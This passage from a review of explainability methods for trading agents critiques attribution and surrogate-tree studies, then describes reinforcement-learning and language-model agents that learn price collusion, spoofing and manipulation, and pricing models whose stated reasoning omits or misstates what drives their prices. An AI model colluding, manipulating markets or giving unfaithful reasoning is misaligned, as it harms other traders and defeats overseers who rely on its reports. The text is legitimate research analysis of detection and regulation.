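Saidd concludes that the parts interact, since adding parts sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The differences may also be largely due to chance. Each variant was trained once, and all the results come from the training data, although the dataset included another year of prices. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent that could use both pyramiding and martingale trading returned 13.1%, compared with 57.1% in the table. The settings listed for the two runs don't explain this gap, which is larger than the change between any two consecutive variants.

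The last column is the most informative. The full reward penalised adding to losing positions, yet the agent trained on it did this more than the agent trained on profit alone. In the other experiment, the average depth was 0.096 for martingale trading and 0.086 for pyramiding, although the martingale penalty was 2.4 times as large. Saidd nevertheless judges that the penalties shaped behaviour in the intended direction. One run of each is not enough to decide this, but the figures give a designer good reason to check whether the penalty works.

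Each retrained variant is a new agent with its own policy, so comparing variants shows the effects of design choices but doesn't explain why any one agent made a particular trade.

### Four agents and a rising market

Portelli applied more methods to more agents than any of the other studies. He trained PPO, A2C and two algorithms made for continuous actions, DDPG and TD3, on the 30 Dow companies from January 2009 to June 2020, then tested them over the 251 trading days from July 2020 to June 2021. Each agent started with $1 million and paid 0.1% on every trade. The explanations had four layers: feature attributions, tests of those attributions, surrogate trees, and a regression that linked the attributions to returns.

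The agents finished with $1.32 million to $1.46 million and Sharpe ratios of 1.80 to 2.25. Portelli compares these ratios with values of about 1.1 to 1.5 in earlier studies. But in Guan and Liu's results, which cover almost the same period, the Dow index itself had a ratio of 2.0, so the market's performance probably explains much of the agents' success.

The thesis also divides each day's training reward by 1 + 0.05σ, where σ is the recent volatility of daily returns, to make the agents more cautious. If σ is 1%, the divisor is 1.0005, so the adjustment hardly changes the reward. It also has the wrong effect on losing days, because dividing a loss makes it smaller.

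### Do the agent's reasons change with the market?

For all four agents, SHAP gave high scores to Bollinger bands, which are lines above and below a share's recent average price that move further apart when the price is volatile. The shares and indicators that mattered most changed over time. For PPO in August and September 2020, the leading inputs included measures of how strongly JPMorgan's and Goldman Sachs's shares were trending. In November and December, the leading inputs were the lower Bollinger bands for Boeing, Salesforce and IBM.

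Portelli labels a day bullish if the return over the last 60 days was unusually high, bearish if it was unusually low, and sideways otherwise. Portelli interprets the changes in attribution as a response to these market regimes, with more emphasis on volatility signals in later periods.

A rising market could explain part of this pattern more simply. Integrated gradients scores an input by multiplying the network's average slope by the input's distance from a baseline, here zero. The thesis scaled each input to run from −1 to 1, and a Bollinger band rises with the share's price. If a band goes from 0.5 to 1.0 while the slope stays at 0.1, its score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. Upper bands could therefore become more prominent as prices rise, without any change in how the agent responds to them.

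The test period is also too short to separate the effect of market regime from the effect of date. It contains only four non-overlapping 60-day periods, so a difference between bullish and sideways markets could just as well be a difference between autumn and spring. Bearish days were so rare that Portelli calls the bearish rankings only indicative.

The charts of leading inputs also omit most of each agent's sensitivity. The ten inputs with the steepest gradients accounted for only 8.3% to 9.7% of the total for each agent, and the top twenty for 14.1% to 16.6%. These shares are better evidence that sensitivity was spread across many inputs than that it was focused on a small subset of indicators, which is how Portelli describes it.

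### Masking the important inputs

The thesis tested the SHAP rankings by masking the inputs to a logistic regression, not to the agents themselves. Portelli fitted the regression to predict whether an agent would buy, hold or sell overall, and measured how often it was right as more inputs were set to zero. If a ranking is good, masking the top inputs should lower accuracy most and masking the bottom ones least, with random inputs in between.

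| Agent | Nothing masked | Top inputs masked | Random inputs masked | Bottom inputs masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.0% | 42.9% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| A2C | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DDPG | 50.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| TD3 | 47.6% | 51.8% | 46.1% | 51.3% |

PPO clearly shows the expected order. A2C shows it by less than one percentage point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on a sample of this size. For DDPG, masking the top inputs did less harm than masking random ones. For TD3, it also did less harm than masking the bottom ones. For every agent except PPO, the regression was more accurate without the supposedly important inputs than with all inputs present. Portelli still calls the order "directionally consistent" for the other agents, which is wrong for DDPG and TD3.

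Even PPO's result is indirect. It shows that the inputs SHAP ranked highly for the agent also matter to a regression that gets the agent's direction right about half the time.

The thesis's figures don't support its claim that, of the four attribution methods, SHAP best combines accuracy with stability. SHAP was the least stable method for all four agents, scoring 1.03 to 1.33 on a measure where lower is better, while plain gradients scored 0.48 to 0.57. The masking table covers only the SHAP rankings, so it can't show that they are more accurate than the other methods' rankings.

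### Thirty trades in one label

Each day, the agents choose thirty numbers between −1 and 1, one for each stock, where −1 is the largest possible sale and 1 the largest possible purchase. A small decision tree can't easily describe thirty decisions at once, so Portelli averaged the numbers, rounded the result to −1 (sell), 0 (hold) or 1 (buy), and trained the tree to predict this label.

The label discards most of what the agent does, including how it chooses between shares, which is a portfolio agent's main task. For example, an agent that buys as much as it can of 15 shares and sells as much as it can of the other 15 has an average action of 0, so one of its busiest possible days is labelled a hold.

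The shares of the three labels are also puzzling. Under the stated rule, a day counts as a buy only if the average is above 0.5, which means large purchases across most of the portfolio. A2C's days were 33.9% buy, 33.1% hold and 33.1% sell, so by this rule it tried to buy heavily on a third of days and sell heavily on another third. Such an even split would be easier to explain if the thresholds had been chosen to produce three equal groups.

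The table compares each tree with a rule that always predicts the agent's most frequent label.

| Agent | Most frequent label | Tree, all days | Tree, bullish days | Tree, sideways days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 33.9% | 48.6% | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| PPO | 35.5% | 56.2% | 62.1% | 49.0% |
| DDPG | 34.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| TD3 | 45.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% | 55.9% |

The trees beat the simple rule by 12 to 24 percentage points, so they captured some pattern in the labels. But a tree with 12 to 15 leaves can fit a good deal of chance variation in only 251 days. If the trees were scored on the same days they were fitted to, part of this margin would disappear on new days. A reader who used the trees to predict even the agents' overall direction would still be wrong on 42% to 51% of days.

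The A2C row can't be right. The tree agreed with the agent on 68.4% of bullish days and 51.7% of sideways days, but on only 48.6% of all days. An overall rate has to lie between the rates for its parts. The bullish and sideways figures cover only 240 of the 251 days, but the missing 11 days don't explain the discrepancy, because 51.7% of 240 days is already 124 matches, while 48.6% of 251 days is only 122.

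Bearish days among the 240 could lower the overall rate, but only if the tree was almost always wrong on them. The two sets of figures more likely come from different trees or samples. Fitting a separate tree to each regime, for example, would raise both scores. Both of DDPG's regime scores are also above its overall score, but there the missing days could just about explain the difference.

Portelli concludes that trees describe A2C and PPO better in rising markets and DDPG and TD3 better in sideways ones, but the figures for TD3 suggest the opposite.

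The trees and the attributions also differ on which inputs matter. Five inputs account for all the splits in the trees: three momentum and trend indicators, a measure of how strongly prices are trending, and turbulence, an index of unusual movements across the whole market. Turbulence has 60% of the weight in PPO's tree. Bollinger bands, which SHAP ranked among the most important inputs for every agent, are not used in any split.

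### Can attributions explain returns?

The fourth layer tries to connect the agent's inputs to its profits. Portelli calculates the average daily return in each 60-day window and fits a linear regression:

average return in window k = β₁a₁ₖ + β₂a₂ₖ + … + error

Here a₁ₖ is the attribution score of input 1 in window k, and β₁ is that input's estimated contribution to the return. The regression is used to find inputs whose scores were high when returns were high.

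A test of 251 days contains 192 windows of 60 days, but neighbouring windows share 59 days, and only four fit without overlapping. If all six indicators for all 30 shares enter the regression, it must estimate 180 coefficients from effectively about four independent observations. Many different sets of coefficients would then fit almost equally well.

Trends make this worse. Suppose an input's score is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive windows, and the average daily return is 0.05%, 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.20%. The regression fits perfectly, but it would fit just as well if we replaced the score with the window number. In a year when most shares rose, many inputs could pass such a test.

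Portelli reports that Boeing's lower Bollinger band contributed positively to PPO's returns in every window, with narrow margins of error. The margins come from drawing windows at random 1,000 times, which treats overlapping windows as independent evidence and so makes the result look more certain than it is.

More data would properly narrow the margins of error, but the coefficients still wouldn't show what caused the returns. An attribution describes what influenced the agent's action, while the return also depends on what prices did next. If Boeing's band scores highly in months when the whole market rises, the market's gains will inflate the band's coefficient. A direct test would hold the band at an ordinary level, replay the same prices and measure how much the agent's return changes.

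### Putting the explanations into words

Portelli also had three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, turn these results into written explanations of 144 decisions. Each prompt gave the agent's action, its reward, the market regime and results from the four layers, along with a list of the inputs the model could mention. Some prompts added worked examples, a summary of earlier market conditions or a what-if question. Some addressed novices and others experts.

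The thesis measures hallucination as the share of inputs mentioned in an explanation that are not on the list. If an explanation mentions 20 inputs and two are not on the list, the rate is 10%. Portelli acknowledges that this measure catches invented inputs but not false statements about real ones. For example, if volatility counted against a purchase and the model writes that it encouraged the purchase, the error does not raise the rate.

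With structured prompts, the models stayed closer to the list than with a bare prompt, and their wording was closer to that of reference texts. A program had written those texts from the same records, so a high score mainly shows that the model repeated its input. If the input was wrong, a model that followed it closely would repeat the error in clear English.

Twelve novices, mostly students or early in their careers, with some experience of finance, then rated seven charts, each followed by a written explanation. They scored them from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, trust and usefulness. They found the charts and text together clear, moderately trustworthy and helpful, and said the text was particularly useful for following the agent's reasoning.

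Everyone saw the chart before the text, so they already knew the subject when they read the text, which gave it an advantage. Showing the text first to half the group would have separated the effect of order from the effect of format. The ratings also don't measure understanding, since nobody had to predict a trade. One of the charts showed part of the TD3 tree, whose action differs from the agent's on 43% of days, and a reader could find the chart clear without learning about this difference.

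### Faults and losses

PPO's maximum drawdown in the thesis was 22.7%, a fault worth investigating because the figure was 9.4% in the published benchmark that Portelli was reproducing and less than 9% for each of the other three agents. PPO's annual return and volatility were close to the benchmark's, so the high drawdown may even be a calculation error.

The thesis links the loss to Boeing's lower Bollinger band and similar inputs, which scored highly in late 2020 when the drawdown occurred. But in the regression, the same band contributes positively in every window, so the two layers give opposite impressions of its effect. Portelli made the link only after the loss was known. Nobody used the attributions to predict the loss or changed Boeing's inputs to see whether it would shrink.

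None of the other studies used an explanation to predict a loss either. Kumar and colleagues warned against losing trades only after those trades had lost money, and de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues did not compare their explanations with any returns. The closest thing to a discovered fault is the martingale trading in Saidd's results, which was found by counting the agent's actions, without explaining any of its decisions.

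The studies' findings about the agents are much narrower than what their charts display. SHAP identified inputs that help predict PPO's overall direction, and small trees can predict the direction of all four of Portelli's agents somewhat better than a constant guess. The most specific finding about any trading agent is still the rule that Dispoto and colleagues extracted from an order book, to buy when the bids at the best price outnumber the offers. Traders can check that rule against new data and see when it fails. The claims that an agent follows Apple as a market leader, or turns to volatility signals when the regime changes, could be tested the same way, but so far they are interpretations of charts.

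Researchers could trust an explanation more if they used it to make a correct prediction before the test period began. For example, if attributions suggest that a PPO agent depends heavily on Boeing, researchers could predict that a sharp fall in Boeing's share price will make the agent trade badly, write down how large a loss they expect, and then simulate the fall. Repeating the simulation with a randomly chosen company would show whether the attribution was more informative than a random pick.

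## Could an explanation reveal that a market agent has learned to collude or manipulate?

If an agent's only reward is profit, a dollar it earns by misleading other traders counts as much as a dollar it earns by forecasting prices well. Training raises the Q-value of whatever actions led to the dollar, so an agent can learn harmful conduct that its designer neither wanted nor thought of. Such conduct includes collusion, where competitors keep their profits high by holding back from competing, and manipulation, where a trader distorts the price to profit from other people's reactions. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to manipulate. In later simulations, agents learned both kinds of conduct without being instructed to.

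### Pricing agents that punish price cuts

In the best-known experiment, which concerns sellers rather than traders, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning agents sell similar products in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*). In each period, both agents simultaneously chose one of 15 prices, and each agent's reward was its profit. The state consisted of the two prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible states. The agents chose prices at random at first, then did so less often over time. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and normally stopped a run once neither agent's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

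They compared the profits with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller can earn more in a single period by changing its own price. At the monopoly price, about 1.92, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. The profit gain measures where the agents end up between the two:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

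If both agents charge 1.78, each earns a profit of about 0.323 per period under the model's demand formula, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit gain is about 0.88. Across the learning settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the average gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

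High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the agents might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To test for this, the researchers forced one trained agent to cut its price for one period, returned it to its learned policy, and recorded what both agents did next. Both charged low prices in the following period and then raised them gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods.

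In runs where both agents had settled on a price of 1.78, when one was forced to cut its price, the other responded by charging about 1.54. If the forced price were 1.60, the agent that cut would earn 0.355 instead of 0.323 for one period, but each agent would earn only 0.250 once both charged about 1.54. This punishment made more than 95% of forced cuts unprofitable overall. Agents with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a cut, and they priced close to the competitive level.

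A small forced price cut is a better test than a large one. After a large cut, to 1.60, a reply of 1.54 could pass for ordinary competition, because the most profitable price for the next period alone is about 1.53 if the other seller stays at 1.60. A seller that merely matches its rival would answer a small cut with an equally small one, but these agents both dropped their prices well below the forced price.

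### Why ordinary play hides the punishment

In 64% of runs, both agents settled on constant prices, so a recording of their play contains only one of the 225 states. A surrogate that always charges 1.78 would have 100% fidelity on that recording but would not reproduce the price war that punishes price cuts and keeps the price there. DAgger would not help, because the surrogate would also charge 1.78 and never reach another state. VIPER would not help either, because it can only give more weight to states already in the recording. The recording would show the punishment only if it included forced or random price cuts.

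Even the complete policy is hard to describe. Calvano and colleagues had both agents' full tables, but the response to a price cut varied erratically with the size of the cut and from run to run. Averaging the tables across runs gave almost the same, fairly competitive price in every state. A clear pattern appeared when the researchers used both tables to follow the agents from each state to the next. In 92% of runs, all 225 states led back to the agents' usual high prices. The researchers needed both tables to see this because each one contains only half of the pattern.

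Action attribution has a similar problem. Conditional Shapley values compare a decision with the average over the states the agent visits, so if the agent visits only one state, every score is zero. A baseline in which the rival charges a competitive price could give the rival's last price a high score, but this would show only that the agent reacts to its rival, which an honest price-matcher also does.

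Reward decomposition can't separate competitive profit from collusive profit, because both are revenue minus cost. Splitting the expected profit by time, as temporal policy decomposition does, is more promising. For the cut to 1.60, accurate predictions would be profits of 0.355 immediately and 0.250 one step later, compared with 0.323 at both steps without the cut. A reader could then see that the agent expects a price war. But the agent has little recent experience of price cuts once it stops experimenting, so its predictions for them may be poor. Calvano and colleagues did not apply any of these three methods, so these expectations are untested inferences from their set-up.

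### Two routes to collusive trading profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended the question to financial markets. In their main simulations, two Q-learning speculators trade a new asset each period and know its value beforehand. Noise traders buy and sell at random, another group of investors responds to the price but not to news, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. A large order moves the price against both speculators. In the paper's benchmark formulas, each speculator trades a quarter less and earns an eighth more when the two form a cartel than when they compete.

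With little noise trading and many investors who ignore news, the speculators reached a profit gain of about 0.75, or roughly 10% more profit than under competition. They followed a price-trigger strategy, trading cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately with the last asset's value, and aggressively after a stronger move. Aggressive trading lowered both speculators' profits.

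Dou and colleagues tested for collusion by forcing one agent to trade more aggressively for one period. That agent earned more and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and both did worse than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the agents' state, the agents could not learn the strategy and the profit gain fell to zero.

With heavy noise trading, the agents still earned collusive profits, but a forced deviation produced no reaction. Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to a learning error they call over-pruning. An aggressive order loses a lot if the noise traders happen to trade in the same direction. The agent then gives that order a low Q-value and stops choosing it, so the value is never corrected. A lucky gain causes no lasting error, because the agent keeps choosing the order until later results correct its value. Both agents therefore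 drift towards cautious trading, which happens to benefit both.

The forced deviation gives a different combination of results in each case:

| Agents | Deviating agent's profit in that period | Reaction in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | Falls | None |
| Price-trigger collusion | Rises | Both trade aggressively |
| Over-pruning | Rises | None |

An auditor who looked only for punishment would therefore fail to flag the over-pruning agents. The auditor also has to measure the deviating agent's profit, which takes many repetitions in a noisy market. For tests of this kind, Dou and colleagues averaged 10,000 simulated paths in each of 1,000 runs.

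Attribution could be more useful here than in the pricing experiment. Each asset is new, so the last price contains no information about its value, and a competitive trader would ignore it. A high attribution score for the last price would be a clear warning. In real markets, traders use past prices to make forecasts, so the same score could have a legitimate explanation. In the over-pruning case, attribution would show an agent responding to the asset's value as a competitive trader does, but less strongly. Nobody could tell that the response was too weak without knowing how strongly a competitive trader would respond.

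A surrogate is also more likely to reveal price-trigger collusion than collusion with constant prices. The market occasionally triggers a phase of aggressive trading on its own, so an ordinary record may contain some examples of punishment.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues' paper itself denies any agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion under the definition Calvano and colleagues use, which requires punishment. Brown's objection to the word is reasonable, but other traders face a less liquid market and less informative prices in both cases. Because there is no agreement for an explanation to uncover, an auditor should look for a pattern of behaviour.

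A stronger reason for caution is that all of this happened in simulations. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) argues that the results are credible for real markets because the agents cannot distinguish the laboratory from the field. But real markets may still differ from the simulated ones, and the study's results depend on the amount of noise and the mix of investors. The agents also took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle.

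### Orders that the agent will cancel

Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone trades against them. It can create a false impression of supply or demand. Spoofers exploit rules like the one that Dispoto and colleagues extracted from their trading agent, which was to buy when the bids outnumber the offers.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tested whether an agent would discover spoofing by itself. The simulated market included ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from order-book imbalance. The Q-learning agent could buy at once, place a bid slightly below the market price, replace or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small cost for every request to the exchange. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of 20 actions, using examples from a hand-written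 spoofing program.

The table compares this agent with a restricted one that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and with two guided agents. For one guided agent, Byrd reduced the reward for a profitable sale when the detector gave a high spoofing score. For the other, he made actions less likely if they would raise that score.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Imbalance traders' average loss | Detector's average score |
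|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | $1,776 | 0.000 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | $756,587 | 0.755 |
| Guided through rewards | $19,987 | $86,130 | 0.072 |
| Guided through actions | $21,871 | $83,964 | 0.043 |

A surrogate would suit this agent well because its state has only seven yes-or-no inputs, which makes at most 128 states. Byrd wrote a spoofing policy by hand in the same terms, and its main rules are easy to follow:

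- While holding shares and waiting for a higher price, place bids below the market.
- When the price reaches the profit target, or losses reach their limit, sell.
- If any bids remain after the sale, cancel them.

If a tree fitted to the learned agent contained similar rules, a reader who knew about spoofing would recognise the strategy. The reader would not need to force a deviation to see it, because spoofing is part of the agent's ordinary trading. But the reader has to follow the rules in order, since each action is harmless by itself. An attribution for the cancellation, for example, might correctly show that the agent had open bids and no shares, which would make the cancellation look routine.

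Reward decomposition would need to do more than separate profit from costs. The designer could split profit into the gain on shares the agent already owns and the gain on shares the new bid might buy. Suppose placing a bid instead of doing nothing changes these gains by +40 and −5 respectively, and costs 1 in fees. The agent then expects to profit from the bid only if other traders react to it, and expects to lose if anyone accepts it. A genuine bid would get most of its value from the shares it might buy. If the firm reports both gains as "trading profit", the decomposition won't show this difference.

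Byrd concludes that the guided agents earned good profits without learning to spoof. But the imbalance traders still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did with the restricted agent, which casts doubt on this conclusion. The guided agents may still have spoofed, but less often, or found a form of manipulation that the detector had not learned. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. He also cites earlier work in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as market making, which means offering to both buy and sell.

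More capable learners may manipulate the market together. Goldstein describes a follow-up paper with Dou and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, in which the Q-learning agents can anticipate how the market will develop. After good news, they buy until the price exceeds the asset's true value, attract traders who follow price trends, and then sell together. A surrogate that included the asset's true value could expose this strategy by containing a rule to keep buying above that value. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true value, so the same purchases might look like optimism about the asset.

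### Language models that set prices

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that Q-learning agents often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model can start setting prices from written instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that such agents reached prices above the competitive level on their own. The wording of their instructions affected these prices, and concern about price wars contributed to them.

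Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language models in a harsher market, where products are identical and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. In that market, most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language models that saw the full price history and set a price every period kept prices high when they played each other. When the models playing each other instead saw a summary of past results and chose probabilities for a range of prices, typically once every 25 periods, prices moved towards the competitive level.

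This study comes closest to applying a policy surrogate to the problem. The researchers wrote a simple algorithm that imitates how the models update their price probabilities. It keeps most of the previous probabilities, favours prices that were recently profitable, and tries only a few higher prices. They found that this algorithm is enough to explain both the competitive prices and the way these models undercut slower learners. However, it describes the agents that moved towards competition, and the study has no equivalent for those that kept prices high, which a competition authority would most want to understand.

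The contrast also shows that checking a model and its instructions is not enough. An explanation of an agent that sets prices every 25 periods may be wrong for an agent that uses the same model but sets prices every period. Reward decomposition can't be applied to either agent, because the objective is a sentence in the agent's instructions, not a formula. But language-model agents, unlike Q-learning agents, can state a reason for each price.

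### Do the stated reasons match the behaviour?

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the reasoning and behaviour of nine language models in markets with two or three sellers. The models explained their thinking before setting a price in each of 300 rounds. For two sellers, the method works as follows:

1. Use another language model to list the causal claims in the reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my sales".
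2. Use statistical tests to find which variables help to predict which others in the recorded data.
3. Compare the two sets of links. The closer the match, the more faithful the reasoning.
4. Separately, compare the attitude the model states, competitive or cooperative, with the attitude its prices suggest.

Models with faithful reasoning did not always price competitively. With three sellers, GPT-5's stated links matched its behaviour perfectly, yet it kept prices above the competitive level in both markets. The most collusive model's reasoning was accurate about its cooperative intentions but wrong about what influenced its prices. Lee and Park conclude that reading a model's reasoning can't be the only safeguard against collusion.

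That conclusion is sound, but the results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that such monitoring cannot detect collusion. The most collusive model accurately reported its cooperative intentions in its reasoning, so someone reading it could have found them. GPT-5's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with three sellers the method counts a stated link if a model mentions a rival's price or strategy in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. That is easy when the model sees that rival's price every round.

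The statistical tests also cannot detect the influence of a price that never changes, and neither can a surrogate trained on constant prices. If two agents keep their prices steady because each expects a cut to start a price war, the method would mark a true statement about the influence of the rival's price as unfaithful. This might partly explain why the most collusive model scored badly. The behavioural side of the comparison also omits fear of a price war, the reason identified in the 2024 study, because no recorded variable measures it.

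Lee and Park cite tests outside markets in which researchers inserted hints into questions, and reasoning models mentioned using the hints less than 20% of the time. A pricing agent could similarly respond to a rival's price without mentioning it.

Forced deviations could test a stated reason more directly. If an agent writes that it keeps its price high to avoid a price war, researchers can rerun the same round many times, with the rival forced to make a small price cut in half of the runs. If the agent responds with a much larger cut, it takes part in the kind of price war it describes. If it never responds, its own behaviour doesn't support the stated fear, but the rival might still retaliate. The researchers could check this by forcing the agent to make a small cut and seeing whether the rival retaliates.

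## What must firms be able to explain about automated trading?

Regulators already require firms to test, limit and record their automated trading. The same rules apply whether a person wrote the program or an agent learned its policy from rewards. They contain much more about controls than about reasons for trades.

### The EU's rules on algorithmic trading

The main EU law is MiFID II, a 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments. It covers algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which regulators call RTS 6. A firm has to:

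- test an algorithm before using or substantially updating it, to make sure that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works in stressed markets
- set limits in advance on its orders and positions, and on how many instruments and exchanges it trades
- block orders whose price, value or size is outside set limits, and switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on
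- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and search all orders and trades for signs of market manipulation
- be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, and know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order
- record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it
- review its algorithms and controls every year, and check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months

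RTS 6 also sets standards for staff. The people who manage the algorithms need technical knowledge of the firm's strategies. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms operate, and enough authority to challenge the traders.

None of these provisions requires a firm to give a reason for an individual trade. If the trading agent buys one unit, the firm must be able to trace the order to the agent and the person in charge of it, but it does not have to show whether order-book imbalance or an expected rebate led the agent to buy.

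### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap with a requirement that trading agents be explainable. Its strictest obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which do not currently include trading systems. The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), confirms this in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). However, the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. Transparency duties may also apply if a system is meant to interact directly with people, for example by chatting with clients.

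ESMA instead bases its case for explainability on RTS 6. It reasons that compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, so these "should be explainable" and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The briefing is not binding, and its discussion of AI doesn't recommend a method or set an accuracy standard.

A firm could probably meet this expectation without any of the methods in the earlier sections. A compliance officer would have a general understanding of how the trading agent operates if they knew that it has three inputs, that its reward includes rebates and an inventory penalty, and that a separate control stops it from owning more than three units.

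The rules also depend on what the computer decides, not on how hard its decisions are to understand. According to ESMA, an order is algorithmic if a program set its price, size or timing, even if a trader approves it before it goes out. If the agent only points out an opportunity, and a trader decides on the order and places it by hand, the trade is not algorithmic. An explanation may be more valuable in this case, because the trader's judgement of the agent's suggestion is the main safeguard.

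ESMA lists retraining among the changes that may call for new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a trading agent retrains every night, and each update changes its action in 0.5% of a fixed set of market states. Comparing each version with the previous night's would only ever show a 0.5% difference, but after 20 nights the agent could act differently from the tested version in up to 10% of those states. A firm should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested. The calculation is the same as for a surrogate's fidelity, with the new version in place of the surrogate.

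### The UK and the US

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK markets, checked how ten firms that trade with their own money were applying it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, but their understanding of algorithmic trading varied much more. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about it to challenge it effectively. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms were developed.

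Many of the firms kept an inventory describing each algorithm's intended behaviour, which the FCA considers good practice. For an agent trained by reward, this description covers only what the designer wanted. A surrogate fitted to the agent's recorded actions could show whether the agent usually behaves as described.

In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The rule doesn't require a broker to explain how a customer's program chose an order.

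US banks also have guidance on model risk, which is the risk of losses from decisions based on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other banking regulators in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to check a model's design, alongside comparison with other models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

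The Federal Reserve guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI but defines neither. A trading agent trained by reward is an agent in the technical sense, but people usually use "agentic AI" for language models that carry out tasks on their own. A bank could therefore argue that the guidance doesn't cover its trading agent, and an examiner could reasonably disagree.

Firms' own caution may so far have limited the use of opaque trading agents more than any legal duty to explain them. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, including complex deep learning, for core trading and investment. One key reason was that firms thought the risks outweighed the gains, given the systems' lack of interpretability and predictability. The committee expects this to change as the technology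 improves. It has asked the Bank and the FCA to examine the risks of agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

### What regulators say about the limits of explanations

Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) discuss this most directly in *Managing explanations*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. They warn that methods such as SHAP and LIME can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, and that a small change in the inputs can produce a very different explanation. An explanation may also fail to hold for a wider set of cases, or be plausible but misleading. There is no generally accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. The masking and noise tests described earlier illustrate this problem, because they disagree.

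Language models can produce a written reason for each decision, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record one member's more hopeful suggestion that following a language model's reasoning could help firms assess how its decisions evolved. The pricing experiments in the previous section support the more cautious view.

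Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that, under the rules on model risk, explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain. Firms must examine riskier models more closely, and a model gets a higher risk rating if nobody can explain it.

The paper suggests letting a firm use a complex model that falls slightly short of the required standard of explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and circuit breakers, which stop the model in extreme conditions. The paper is about financial models in general, and many of its examples concern lending and insurance. The performance condition would be harder to apply to trading, where a year of rising prices can make an ordinary agent look excellent. A regulator would need to see results from several kinds of market before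 granting an exception.

International bodies have mostly treated explainability as part of good governance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, warned in 2024 that limited explainability could increase model risk at firms with weak governance. They also describe 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggesting that insurers consider simpler models when risks are high or explanation tools are limited. Breeden (2026) writes in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Financial Stability Board is now working on sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI.

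### A trade, a strategy and a control

A request to explain automated trading may concern a single trade, the strategy behind many trades, or the controls that limit them.

Action attribution and reward decomposition can help explain a single trade, while a surrogate is more useful for describing a strategy. ESMA defines a trading strategy as decision logic that pursues a set objective and results in observable behaviour. A rule such as "buy if imbalance is above 0.2 and inventory is below three units" describes that logic in a form a compliance officer can check against the agent's orders. The firm should report the rule along with its fidelity for buying, holding and selling separately.

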